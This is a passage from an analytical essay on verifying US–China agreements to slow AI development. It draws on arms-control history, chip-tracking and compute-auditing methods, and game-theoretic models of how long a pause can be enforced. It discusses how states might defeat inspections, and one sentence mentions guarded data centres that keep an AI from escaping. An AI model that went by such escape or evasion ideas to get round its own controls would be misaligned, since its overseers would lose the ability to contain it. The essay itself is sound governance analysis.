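The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examined account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Their evidence shows that governments worried about what inspectors would learn. It is less clear how often this worry alone prevented an agreement, because earlier scholars considered domestic politics the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents objected because any inspections that could catch the other side cheating would have been too dangerous for their own side.

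AI data centres are hard to inspect for much the same reasons as aircraft factories. The same chips can serve customers or train a new model, so an inspector can't tell from seeing the building whether its owner is complying. The data centres also contain secrets that both countries want to protect, since an inspector who copied a model's weights would give a rival the model itself.

### Soviet biological weapons

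The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. By most accounts the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak.

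In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme for years, but they didn't learn how large it was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

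The Soviet biological weapons programme was hard to detect because its laboratories and fermenters looked like those used to make vaccines or pesticides, and because a small sample of bacteria can quickly grow into a large stock. The state also controlled where its scientists worked, whom they met and whether they could travel. As a result, even a very large project produced little evidence that foreigners could collect from a distance.

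Inspectors might not have found it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention that countries had spent years negotiating. American officials argued that inspections wouldn't catch determined cheats and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and of the country's own biodefence work. Even an open country, then, objected to inspections because of the transparency–security trade-off.

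### Inspectors at Soviet missile factories

The Soviet Union let American inspectors live near one of its missile factories while it was hiding its biological weapons. The inspectors were there under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles.

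Satellites weren't enough to check compliance with the INF Treaty, because trucks carried many of the missiles and could move them at night. In the first round of talks, which ended in 1983, the United States asked to inspect any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

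The two countries agreed to much narrower inspections instead. American inspectors monitored the gates of a plant at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union still made a permitted missile, and Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. A scanner at Votkinsk could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape.

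Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues had also come to believe that inspections were less dangerous than they had thought, and that the armed forces were resisting them more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Gorbachev was making the country more open in other ways, so his decision doesn't show that a more secretive leader would have agreed. But the same political system accepted close inspection of its missiles while running a secret biological weapons programme, so the type of regime can't by itself explain why it allowed inspection in one case and hid its work in the other. Missiles are easier to monitor because they are large and leave a few known factories through gates that inspectors can watch.

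Detection became slower after inspections ended. American inspectors stopped monitoring the missile plant at Votkinsk in 2001, when the INF Treaty's inspection period expired. Russia later developed a new ground-launched cruise missile. American officials believed that tests had begun by about 2008, but the United States did not publicly accuse Russia of violating the treaty until 2014. Russia denied the violation, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

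### CFC-11 from eastern China

Researchers could tell from outside China that someone there was releasing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. Manufacturers had used it mainly to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all members to stop producing the gas by 2010. It also restricts trade with countries that haven't joined.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that worldwide emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012. The gas has no significant natural source, so the increase suggested that someone was producing it illegally.

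Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma helped to locate the source of the CFC-11 emissions. They recorded higher concentrations of the gas when the wind blew from certain parts of China. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly because of increases in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions.

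The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found the probable cause. It reported in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. Chinese authorities increased inspections and prosecuted offenders. Sunyoung Park and colleagues later estimated that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below the average of about 7,200 tonnes a year in 2008–2012.

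Scientists abroad could detect the emissions because the gas drifts across borders and lasts for decades, and because they had long records for comparison. But about five years passed between the start of the increase and the first published warning, which could be far too slow for AI. The offenders also appear to have been companies breaking Chinese law. Beijing could stop them without giving up anything it valued, whereas it would have much more to lose by ending a secret military project.

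The chips and data centres used to develop AI are physical and come from a small number of suppliers, which makes them a bit like missiles. The code and research ideas are much easier to hide and can look like ordinary scientific work, as the Soviet biological programme did. AI development also releases no gas that monitors could detect.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could enforce rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Each state would declare its large data centres and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

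- The declared work is what actually ran on the chips.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The known data centres are not also doing undeclared work.
- No large data centre or collection of chips is hidden.

A government that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these methods is easiest to evade, so the system is only as reliable as its weakest part. Perfect records from every known data centre would be of little use if the government had built another one underground.

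*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could therefore track many new chips from outside China. China also makes its own AI chips, and tracking those would require inspecting Chinese factories or controlling the equipment they use. Millions of existing chips are harder to account for because nobody has kept a central record of them.

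Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of all of them. If 1% of a data centre's chips were missing, a check of 300 would reveal at least one of the gaps about 95% of the time. Cameras and controlled gates could then show whether anyone moved chips between visits. Inspectors have used similar arrangements to monitor missile plants.

A chip could also help prove its location by answering a message from a trusted computer. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. A reply that arrives within that time must have come from within about 150 kilometres, since the signal travels both ways. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but existing chips probably don't protect that key well enough against a powerful government.

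Inspectors could check what a data centre's chips are used for by auditing their computing time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Its operator would declare how it used them, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work on trusted computers to see whether the results matched. Power meters could show whether the chips were being used more heavily than the declarations implied, and network taps could record data passing between chips.

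Methods for checking how chips are used leave a margin of error, and one that is acceptable for a single data centre can be worrying for a whole country. If inspectors could account for 95% of a month's chip time at a data centre with 10,000 chips, the other 5% would equal 500 chips running all month. In a country with a million chips, it would equal 50,000, which might be enough for a prohibited training run.

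Another approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with only slow connections between them. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the connections would be too slow for training a large model across groups in the usual way. Inspectors could check the cables and equipment without reading any code. But the limit might also prevent legitimate uses that need to move more data, such as making video, and new training methods could make it less effective.

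Inspectors could interview staff or run whistleblower programmes, while intelligence agencies could use informants and intercepted messages. These methods might reveal any kind of violation, including attempts to defeat the technical checks.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 how long the main technical methods would take to develop if governments strongly supported them. The table combines their estimates with the two reports' descriptions of what each method needs.

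| Method | What it can show | Estimated readiness | Does the host have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | How many declared chips exist and where | Less than 1 year | Yes |
| Jointly monitored gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Less than 2 years | Yes |
| Location from signal delay | Roughly where a connected chip is | 2–4 years | Yes, though sellers could require it |
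| Secure device added to a chip | Where it is, and possibly what it is doing | 1–2 years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit | Yes |
| Strong security built into new chips | What the chip is doing | About 3–5 years | Yes, though sellers could require it |
| Satellite images | Large construction and power projects | Less than 1 year | No |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know about | Little preparation needed | Yes |
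| Intelligence work | Potentially any violation | Already in use | No |

Most of the methods that could start soonest require people to enter data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, arguing that inspectors who worked beside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for a known data centre where inspectors can go anywhere, but inspections offer much less reassurance about sites the government hasn't declared.

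Advanced technology matters most when governments won't allow extensive access. Baker and colleagues identify six largely separate ways of checking compliance: security features inside the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They find plausible answers to every problem they identify but warn that, unless much more research is done, adversaries could probably defeat the technical methods. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of chips from leading companies. If the flaws were in the hardware, owners might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

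External devices would avoid that expense because inspectors could add them to existing chips. Precise checks might require millions of devices, but one per server rack would be enough if the parties accepted a larger margin of error. Spending on the research has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues mention one set of grants worth $4.1 million in 2024 and another expected to total $2–10 million in 2025.

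### Tests and pilots in 2026

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects that have started to build or test these systems. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that records network traffic and repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's project is the better test because the people looking for weaknesses control the test plan. But Amodo reports no results from either project, and a rack is very small compared with a frontier data centre.

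In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device that would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later ask the operator for the original data and check it against the fingerprint. The researchers have not yet built it, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts.

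Researchers are also trying to let inspectors check private data without seeing it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected a program before running it on private data from more than one organisation, so that they could learn the result without seeing one another's data. If this worked against governments, it could ease the trade-off as the scanner at Votkinsk did, by letting inspectors check one fact about a missile without revealing its design.

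Harack thinks the current technology is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets but wouldn't count on it to withstand the United States or China. He suggests doing the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre that both sides guard. A complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

Governments could try some of these methods sooner by using them to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported chips are and who is using them, partly to learn what would work in a wider agreement. But countries subject to export controls haven't agreed to cooperate. A method that helps the United States expose smuggling may make China more suspicious of the same method in a treaty.

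Even with a secure system, inspectors must be able to measure compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no existing method can reliably show in advance whether an AI model will cause harm. A limit on computing power is therefore easier to verify than a requirement that models be safe.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, argues that inspectors will need to check more than the total computing power used to train a model or the share of computing power devoted to training. An agreement between states that distrust each other would probably have to give inspectors more detailed information, which would increase the risk to each side's secrets.

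### Whose honesty the checks depend on

Baker and colleagues assume that the government being inspected may lie in its declarations, so inspectors would count chips, repeat computations and measure power to try to catch any lies. But most of these checks require the government to let inspectors in, leave their equipment alone and allow them to choose which chips to examine.

Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal of access as evidence of a violation. A similar rule for AI would prevent a state from escaping detection simply by keeping inspectors out. The danger is that a state may refuse for other reasons. In Iraq, Saddam refused access to protect himself, and the United States wrongly took this as a sign of a violation. An agreement would work better if it specified in advance which sites inspectors could visit, what they could ask and how a state could resolve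 suspicions without revealing unrelated secrets.

Whistleblowers are less dependable in closed countries. If each of 300 people who know about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 26%. The calculation is probably too optimistic for a dictatorship, where the same security service can frighten everyone at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of employees, but none gave an early and detailed warning.

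Baker and colleagues suggest offering rewards for information and giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors, so that nobody would stand out by asking for one. This would require a government willing to let inspectors meet its scientists alone, and some way to protect the scientists' relatives and careers after the inspectors left.

Fewer people may also know what a project is doing. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project could need far fewer people. If 30 people know about a project instead of 300, and each has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance of a report again falls to 26%. A project would still need people to build and maintain its data centres, but they might not know what it was training.

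Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host government's permission, and they have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency about suspected nuclear violations. But other countries find their evidence hard to check, and the agencies are sometimes wrong. An accusation against China based only on American intelligence would persuade few people in Beijing and perhaps few elsewhere.

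If officials are hiding a violation on the ruler's orders, better reporting to the ruler won't help. But foreign inspectors could help the ruler too if a company or local government is hiding the violation from him or her. The CFC-11 case seems to have been closer to the second situation, and Gorbachev found that the Soviet armed forces had been hiding their own failings. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow AI development might have the same reason to welcome better information about Chinese laboratories.

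### When a hidden project needs fewer chips

Monitoring chips works best when a dangerous project needs a lot of them, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Some later estimates show a faster decline.

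Suppose a prohibited model needs 50,000 chips for three months today. If the number of chips needed halves every eight months, 6,250 will be enough in two years and about 780 in four. By then the project would be smaller than the ones Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect, which use thousands of chips. Inspectors would have to monitor more small data centres and reduce their margin of error. Detection would be harder still with newer chips, because each can do more work, or if training were spread across several sites.

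An agreement might slow this progress, since researchers need computing power to test new ideas. But a model that needed 50,000 chips when the agreement began would still become easier to build as methods improved. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) similarly concludes that growing chip supplies shorten the time available to respond to a secret advance during a pause.

Governments could also restrict research directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, automated reviews of computer code and sting operations. Many would be difficult to use in a closed country. Any government would also struggle to decide which research to ban, because the same mathematical idea can improve both a medical model and a dangerous one. Inspectors would be examining what scientists think, write and discuss, which would threaten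 intellectual freedom as well as commercial secrets.

Monitoring will probably be most reliable in the first years of an agreement, if it covers most existing chips and dangerous models still need thousands of them. Baker and colleagues doubt that it could indefinitely keep any particular AI capability from spreading. They see its role as ensuring that people understand the newest capabilities and can use them to prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

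## How much time and monitoring an agreement needs

Inspectors can report a violation, but no court or police force can make a great power stop. The other party has to respond itself, so detecting a violation is useful only if that party can still respond effectively.

### Retaliation without an enforcer

States that deal with each other repeatedly can make their restraint conditional on the other's. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two countries that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it attacks. Political scientists call this influence of later dealings on present choices the shadow of the future.

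In the simplest version, each state holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. Whether this deters cheating depends on three payoffs and a discount factor:

- T, the temptation, is what a state gets in a round by racing while the other holds back.
- R, the reward, is what it gets when both hold back.
- P, the punishment, is what it gets when both race.
- δ, the discount factor, is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, from 0 to 1.

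A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

State B's ruler in the earlier illustration, who counts only 40% of the harm from a catastrophe, has a T of 1, an R of 0 and a P of −12. The discount factor must therefore be at least 1/13, or about 0.08, which even a very impatient ruler would meet. The threat is also credible, because if state B races, state A loses less by racing too (30) than by holding back (32.5).

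If the expected outside penalty for cheating is above 1, the ruler does better to comply even in a single round, with no future cooperation to lose. A smaller penalty also helps, since an expected loss of 0.5 lowers the required discount factor to 1/25.

Slow detection weakens the threat. If A needs four rounds to notice, the ruler collects 1 in each of those rounds before the punishment starts, so the discount factor must be at least 0.53. If A needs 12 rounds, the minimum rises to 0.81.

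This reassuring result no longer holds if a single breakout can put the cheat beyond retaliation. Suppose a breakout has a 90% chance of doing so, and that the ruler then does as well in later rounds as under the agreement. The required discount factor rises from 0.08 to 0.45. If success is certain, no amount of patience is enough, because A never gets to retaliate. Decisive power would probably also be worth far more than 1, which would make cheating even more tempting.

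### Time horizons and hard bargaining

A leader's discount factor depends partly on the chance of still being in office. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that rulers have reason to look after their country's future when they feel secure and to take what they can when they expect to fall soon. An autocrat who fears a coup may be as short-sighted as a president who expects to lose an election.

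The more a ruler gains by cheating, the more the ruler must value future rounds for the agreement to hold. When cheating gains the ruler only 1, an 8% chance of surviving to the next round is enough. If racing alone won 100 instead of 10, the ruler would gain 91 by cheating, and the required discount factor would be 0.88. With year-long rounds, a leader who cared only about the time left in office would then need to face less than a 12% chance of losing power each year. Leaders who care about their party or country after they leave can keep the agreement even if they are less secure in office.

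A long future can also delay agreement, a drawback that Fearon thinks earlier theorists missed. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are usually several that both prefer to none but rank differently. The longer an agreement will last, the more it is worth holding out for better terms. Suppose one version is worth 1 unit a year more to China than another, but insisting on it causes a year's delay that leaves China 3 units worse off. China gains by holding out if the agreement will last more than three years. Fearon suggests that such bargaining may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory does.

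A short agreement lowers the stakes in the negotiations, but a fixed end date can give both sides reason to cheat from the start. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so B's ruler would cheat then. A would expect this and race too, so neither side would have anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning can apply to every earlier round. Regular reviews with no fixed final date avoid this problem and give each side less reason to fight over terms it may be able to change later.

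### Leader, follower and response window

A model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines the temptation to cheat with the time left to respond. It has a leading country and a follower six months behind, and the pause begins when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods.

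Diffusion slows as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Suppose the follower is 40 points behind on some scale of capability, gains 1 point a month from its own research, and closes a tenth of the gap each month by copying. It starts by gaining 5 points a month, so it appears to be eight months behind. But if the leader stops, the follower takes about 16 months to catch up. In Gan's example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

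Under an agreement, both countries stop research that makes AI more capable and continue safety research. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader must find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls the time the leader has to do this the follower's response window, although the leader is the one responding.

The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips, even though the gap between their models stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year, and 5.74 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a breakout is therefore fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

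### What monitoring has to achieve, and its price

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other never responds, 1 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors find a breakout in time, the other country restarts development and the country that broke out gets 1. A country that breaks out therefore gets 0.7 more than it would by keeping the agreement if it succeeds, and 1.5 less if it is caught in time, so a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it.

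Discoveries happen at random, at an average rate of m per month while a breakout continues. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. For a 32% chance of discovery within 12 months, inspectors need a system that would find a continuing breakout in 31 months on average. If the window is only 5.74 months, the same chance requires an average of 15 months.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m. Neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from mutual restraint and an open race.

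| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each country would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

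In general, let c be a country's payoff from mutual restraint, b its payoff from an unanswered breakout, r its payoff from an open race, w its window and η the price of monitoring. When the two countries have the same payoffs, an agreement is possible if the shorter of their windows satisfies:

ln[(b − r)/(c − r)]/w ≤ (c − r)/η

The left side of the condition is the monitoring needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring a country will buy. Even when the condition holds, both countries racing is still an equilibrium, so each must trust the other enough to choose restraint.

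Deterring a breakout also takes less monitoring than making one likely to fail. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a breakout that happened anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would buy. A government that fears a reckless or mistaken rival, and not just a calculating one, would find this agreement inadequate.

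### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Agreement possible until |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |

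Matching safety research makes restraint more valuable without making cheating more attractive. Gan's simulations suggest that, with a 36-month pause, it would cut the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. In the game, a cut of that size raises the payoff from mutual restraint to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to check the safety work too, but the benefit remains unless this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

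If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement does not collapse at month 31.8, because so little of the planned 36-month pause remains by then that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating state could catch up. Each month of delay between discovering cheating and responding to it shortens the agreement by about four months, so governments should prepare their response before anyone cheats.

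The window is shorter when the rival is more equal. Copying helps the follower less as it catches up, but its own research keeps producing progress, and does so faster as it adds chips. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would buy that much at Gan's price, but at half that price an agreement could at least begin.

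If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is not decisive. In Gan's example, the agreement can never start if a lead of six months of full-speed progress would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8.

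China is unlikely to accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, but letting it catch up in compute would leave both sides less time to respond. In the model, giving the follower a larger share of the benefits works better than giving it more chips. If the follower expects 55% of control over the outcome instead of 50%, it has more to gain from restraint, and the agreement can last until month 25.7.

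### How far to trust the numbers

Gan doesn't present month 18.9 as a forecast. Gan chose the values placed on survival and control, and the price of monitoring, without evidence. The follower's six-month lag, its 12-month catch-up time and several other inputs come from AI Futures Project, which offered them as judgements in a worked example. The central conclusion, that a fixed lead gives less time to respond as compute grows, is much more reliable than the dates. It holds even when AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to advance from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. That change moves the last date only to month 19.1.

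A bigger weakness is the assumption that being overtaken is decisive. If the follower broke out at the start and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would temporarily overtake the leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts, even if nobody detected the breakout. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to attack.

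Retaliation may also be too dangerous to carry out, so extreme danger can make restraint harder to enforce even as it makes restraint more valuable. The payoffs in the game assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in an open race, but the scenario behind Gan's other numbers implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout with one of its own, so its threat to retaliate isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes retaliation less dangerous, and an agreement becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

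Gan's model counts the resources monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes, and Coe and Vaynman consider that exposure the main obstacle to arms control. In the model, monitoring never raises false alarms, and everyone believes a genuine finding. The model also takes compute growth as given, although governments could agree to slow it.

### What weak accountability would change

Gan gives both countries the same payoffs and doesn't consider how accountable their governments are. The following is an inference from Gan's formulas, not a result Gan reports.

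If the follower's ruler counts only 40% of the risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier illustration, restraint becomes less valuable to the ruler and a breakout more tempting. The critical window then rises from 6.89 months to about 21.7. Since the follower's window is only 12 months at the start, no agreement is possible. An agreement could begin only if the ruler counted at least about 71% of the risk. A ruler who expected to die in the catastrophe would count all of it, and the original dates would apply.

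Closed governments may also lose more by admitting inspectors. If what inspectors learned reduced the ruler's payoff by 0.3, a fifth of the gain from restraint, the agreement would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. Finding violations in a closed country probably also costs more, and in Gan's example doubling the cost of monitoring rules out any agreement. Violations by the more open state should be cheaper to find, so the two sides would not need the same inspections to get the same assurance.

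Retaliation can fail if one government cares much more about the danger than the other. In the simpler two-state example, suppose that a catastrophe means a loss of 300 for each state, but B's ruler counts only a fifth of it. If B races, A's accountable government loses 55 by holding back and 60 by racing, so it holds back. B's ruler can then gain 1 in every round by cheating, without facing any retaliation.

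Outside penalties could partly make up for this. In Gan's model, suppose the ruler who counts 40% of the risk must also leave a deposit abroad, such as a stock of chips, and loses it if inspectors find a breakout in time. A deposit worth 2 to the ruler would make a short pause of about ten months possible, while no pause would be possible without it.

Accountability also affects how quickly a government responds to a violation. An accountable government may need to persuade legislators, allies and voters that the violation is real. The United States took about six years to publicly accuse Russia over its banned cruise missile, and a delay that long would be longer than every window in Gan's example. An autocrat can decide faster, though subordinates may be slow to pass on bad news. Agreeing in advance on what evidence justifies restarting would help both kinds of government.

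### The five-year pause in Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long pause is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, the existing AI systems work on how to make more capable AI safe.

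Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, describes how the agreement is meant to work without trust. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

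Five years is 60 months, nearly twice as long as the most favourable case in Gan's table. But Gan's follower restarts its whole research programme, while a cheat in Plan A has to work with a small hidden stock of chips. Compute also grows more slowly during Plan A's pause. At the growth rates AI Futures Project gives, it would multiply by between 3 and 32 in five years, compared with about 1,000 if it doubled every six months, as in Gan's example. Five years is therefore plausible if inspectors can prevent secret work in the declared data centres. If they can't, the cheat has far more than 1.5% of the chips, and Gan's warning applies.

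*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes how badly that could go. Forethought calculates that total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It uses AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. Companies would also have published new methods that the agreement forbade anyone to use, and a cheat could apply them all at once.

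Plan A proposes that each country put its data centres where the other can destroy them. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted permission from the other side. Forethought doubts that either government could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, or would choose to. A country that retaliated would also lose its own data centres, and then much of its industry, since the cheat could otherwise rebuild. The cheat might meanwhile have copied its best models elsewhere. Forethought also notes that "Presidents will change", and whoever was in office would have to accept these losses purely to prevent a dangerous race.

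This objection is stronger than the comparison with Gan's dates because it concerns the response as well as detection. Any government's threat to destroy most of its own economy is hard to believe. An accountable government would have to explain the losses to voters, and an unaccountable one might lose the wealth that keeps its supporters loyal.

Forethought suggests limiting the number of chips instead and letting software improve slowly. That would leave more time to respond, but improved software is easier for a secret project to steal, and AI that relies on more computing power may be easier to supervise. Forethought isn't sure which is safer. It prefers to start by limiting chips because governments can add data centres later but would be very hard to persuade to destroy valuable ones.

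A pause that lasts too long is also dangerous. The agreement might expire, and Astral Codex Ten points out that the last of the START treaties did so in 2026, after they had limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. Hidden projects would also need less and less computing power, until a university laboratory's equipment was enough. Plan A therefore aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

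### Losing the ability to agree

Governments that delay an agreement may lose the ability to enforce one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. But the analysis also applies to milder restraint, because inspectors need much the same information to slow development as to stop it.

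The need for monitoring increases most clearly once a dangerous model has been created. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors may be able to find, but a few chips may be enough to run it afterwards. Nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted, because training leaves copies on many machines, the weights of the largest openly available models fit into about one terabyte, and the developer is better placed than any outsider to hide a copy. An agreement that began after such a model existed would therefore have to monitor even small groups of chips.

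This is hard to reconcile with Plan A, which pauses only after AI has reached the level of the best human experts. Barnett considers any model that can greatly speed up AI research catastrophically dangerous, because it can help build a more dangerous successor. Plan A relies on guarded data centres with connections too slow to smuggle a model out. That may stop the AI from escaping, but a government that controls the building might still copy it. The case for pausing earlier is therefore strongest when governments distrust each other, even though less capable models would help less with safety research.

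Barnett also sorts these developments by how hard they would be for governments to undo. Better training methods and the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. The spread of chips to unknown places and a society's dependence on ever more capable AI would be difficult to reverse. A government's refusal to admit inspectors is reversible. If that is right, a closed government's reluctance is less worrying than what other countries allow while they wait for it to change.

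Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends inexpensive preparations now. Governments could record where chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chip production concentrated in a few places and pay for research on monitoring. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their most advanced systems can do. This would not commit either country to a pause, but it would give both a baseline for detecting a later breakout.

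## Bringing reluctant governments in: coalitions, payments and pressure

A government that refuses to slow its AI developers today may agree later, but other governments would have to give it a reason. Premise 5 of the pessimistic argument is that restraint fails unless every capable state takes part, and that nobody can bring in the reluctant ones. Environmental treaties offer evidence on both claims because they also need the consent of states that nobody can compel.

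### Who has to take part

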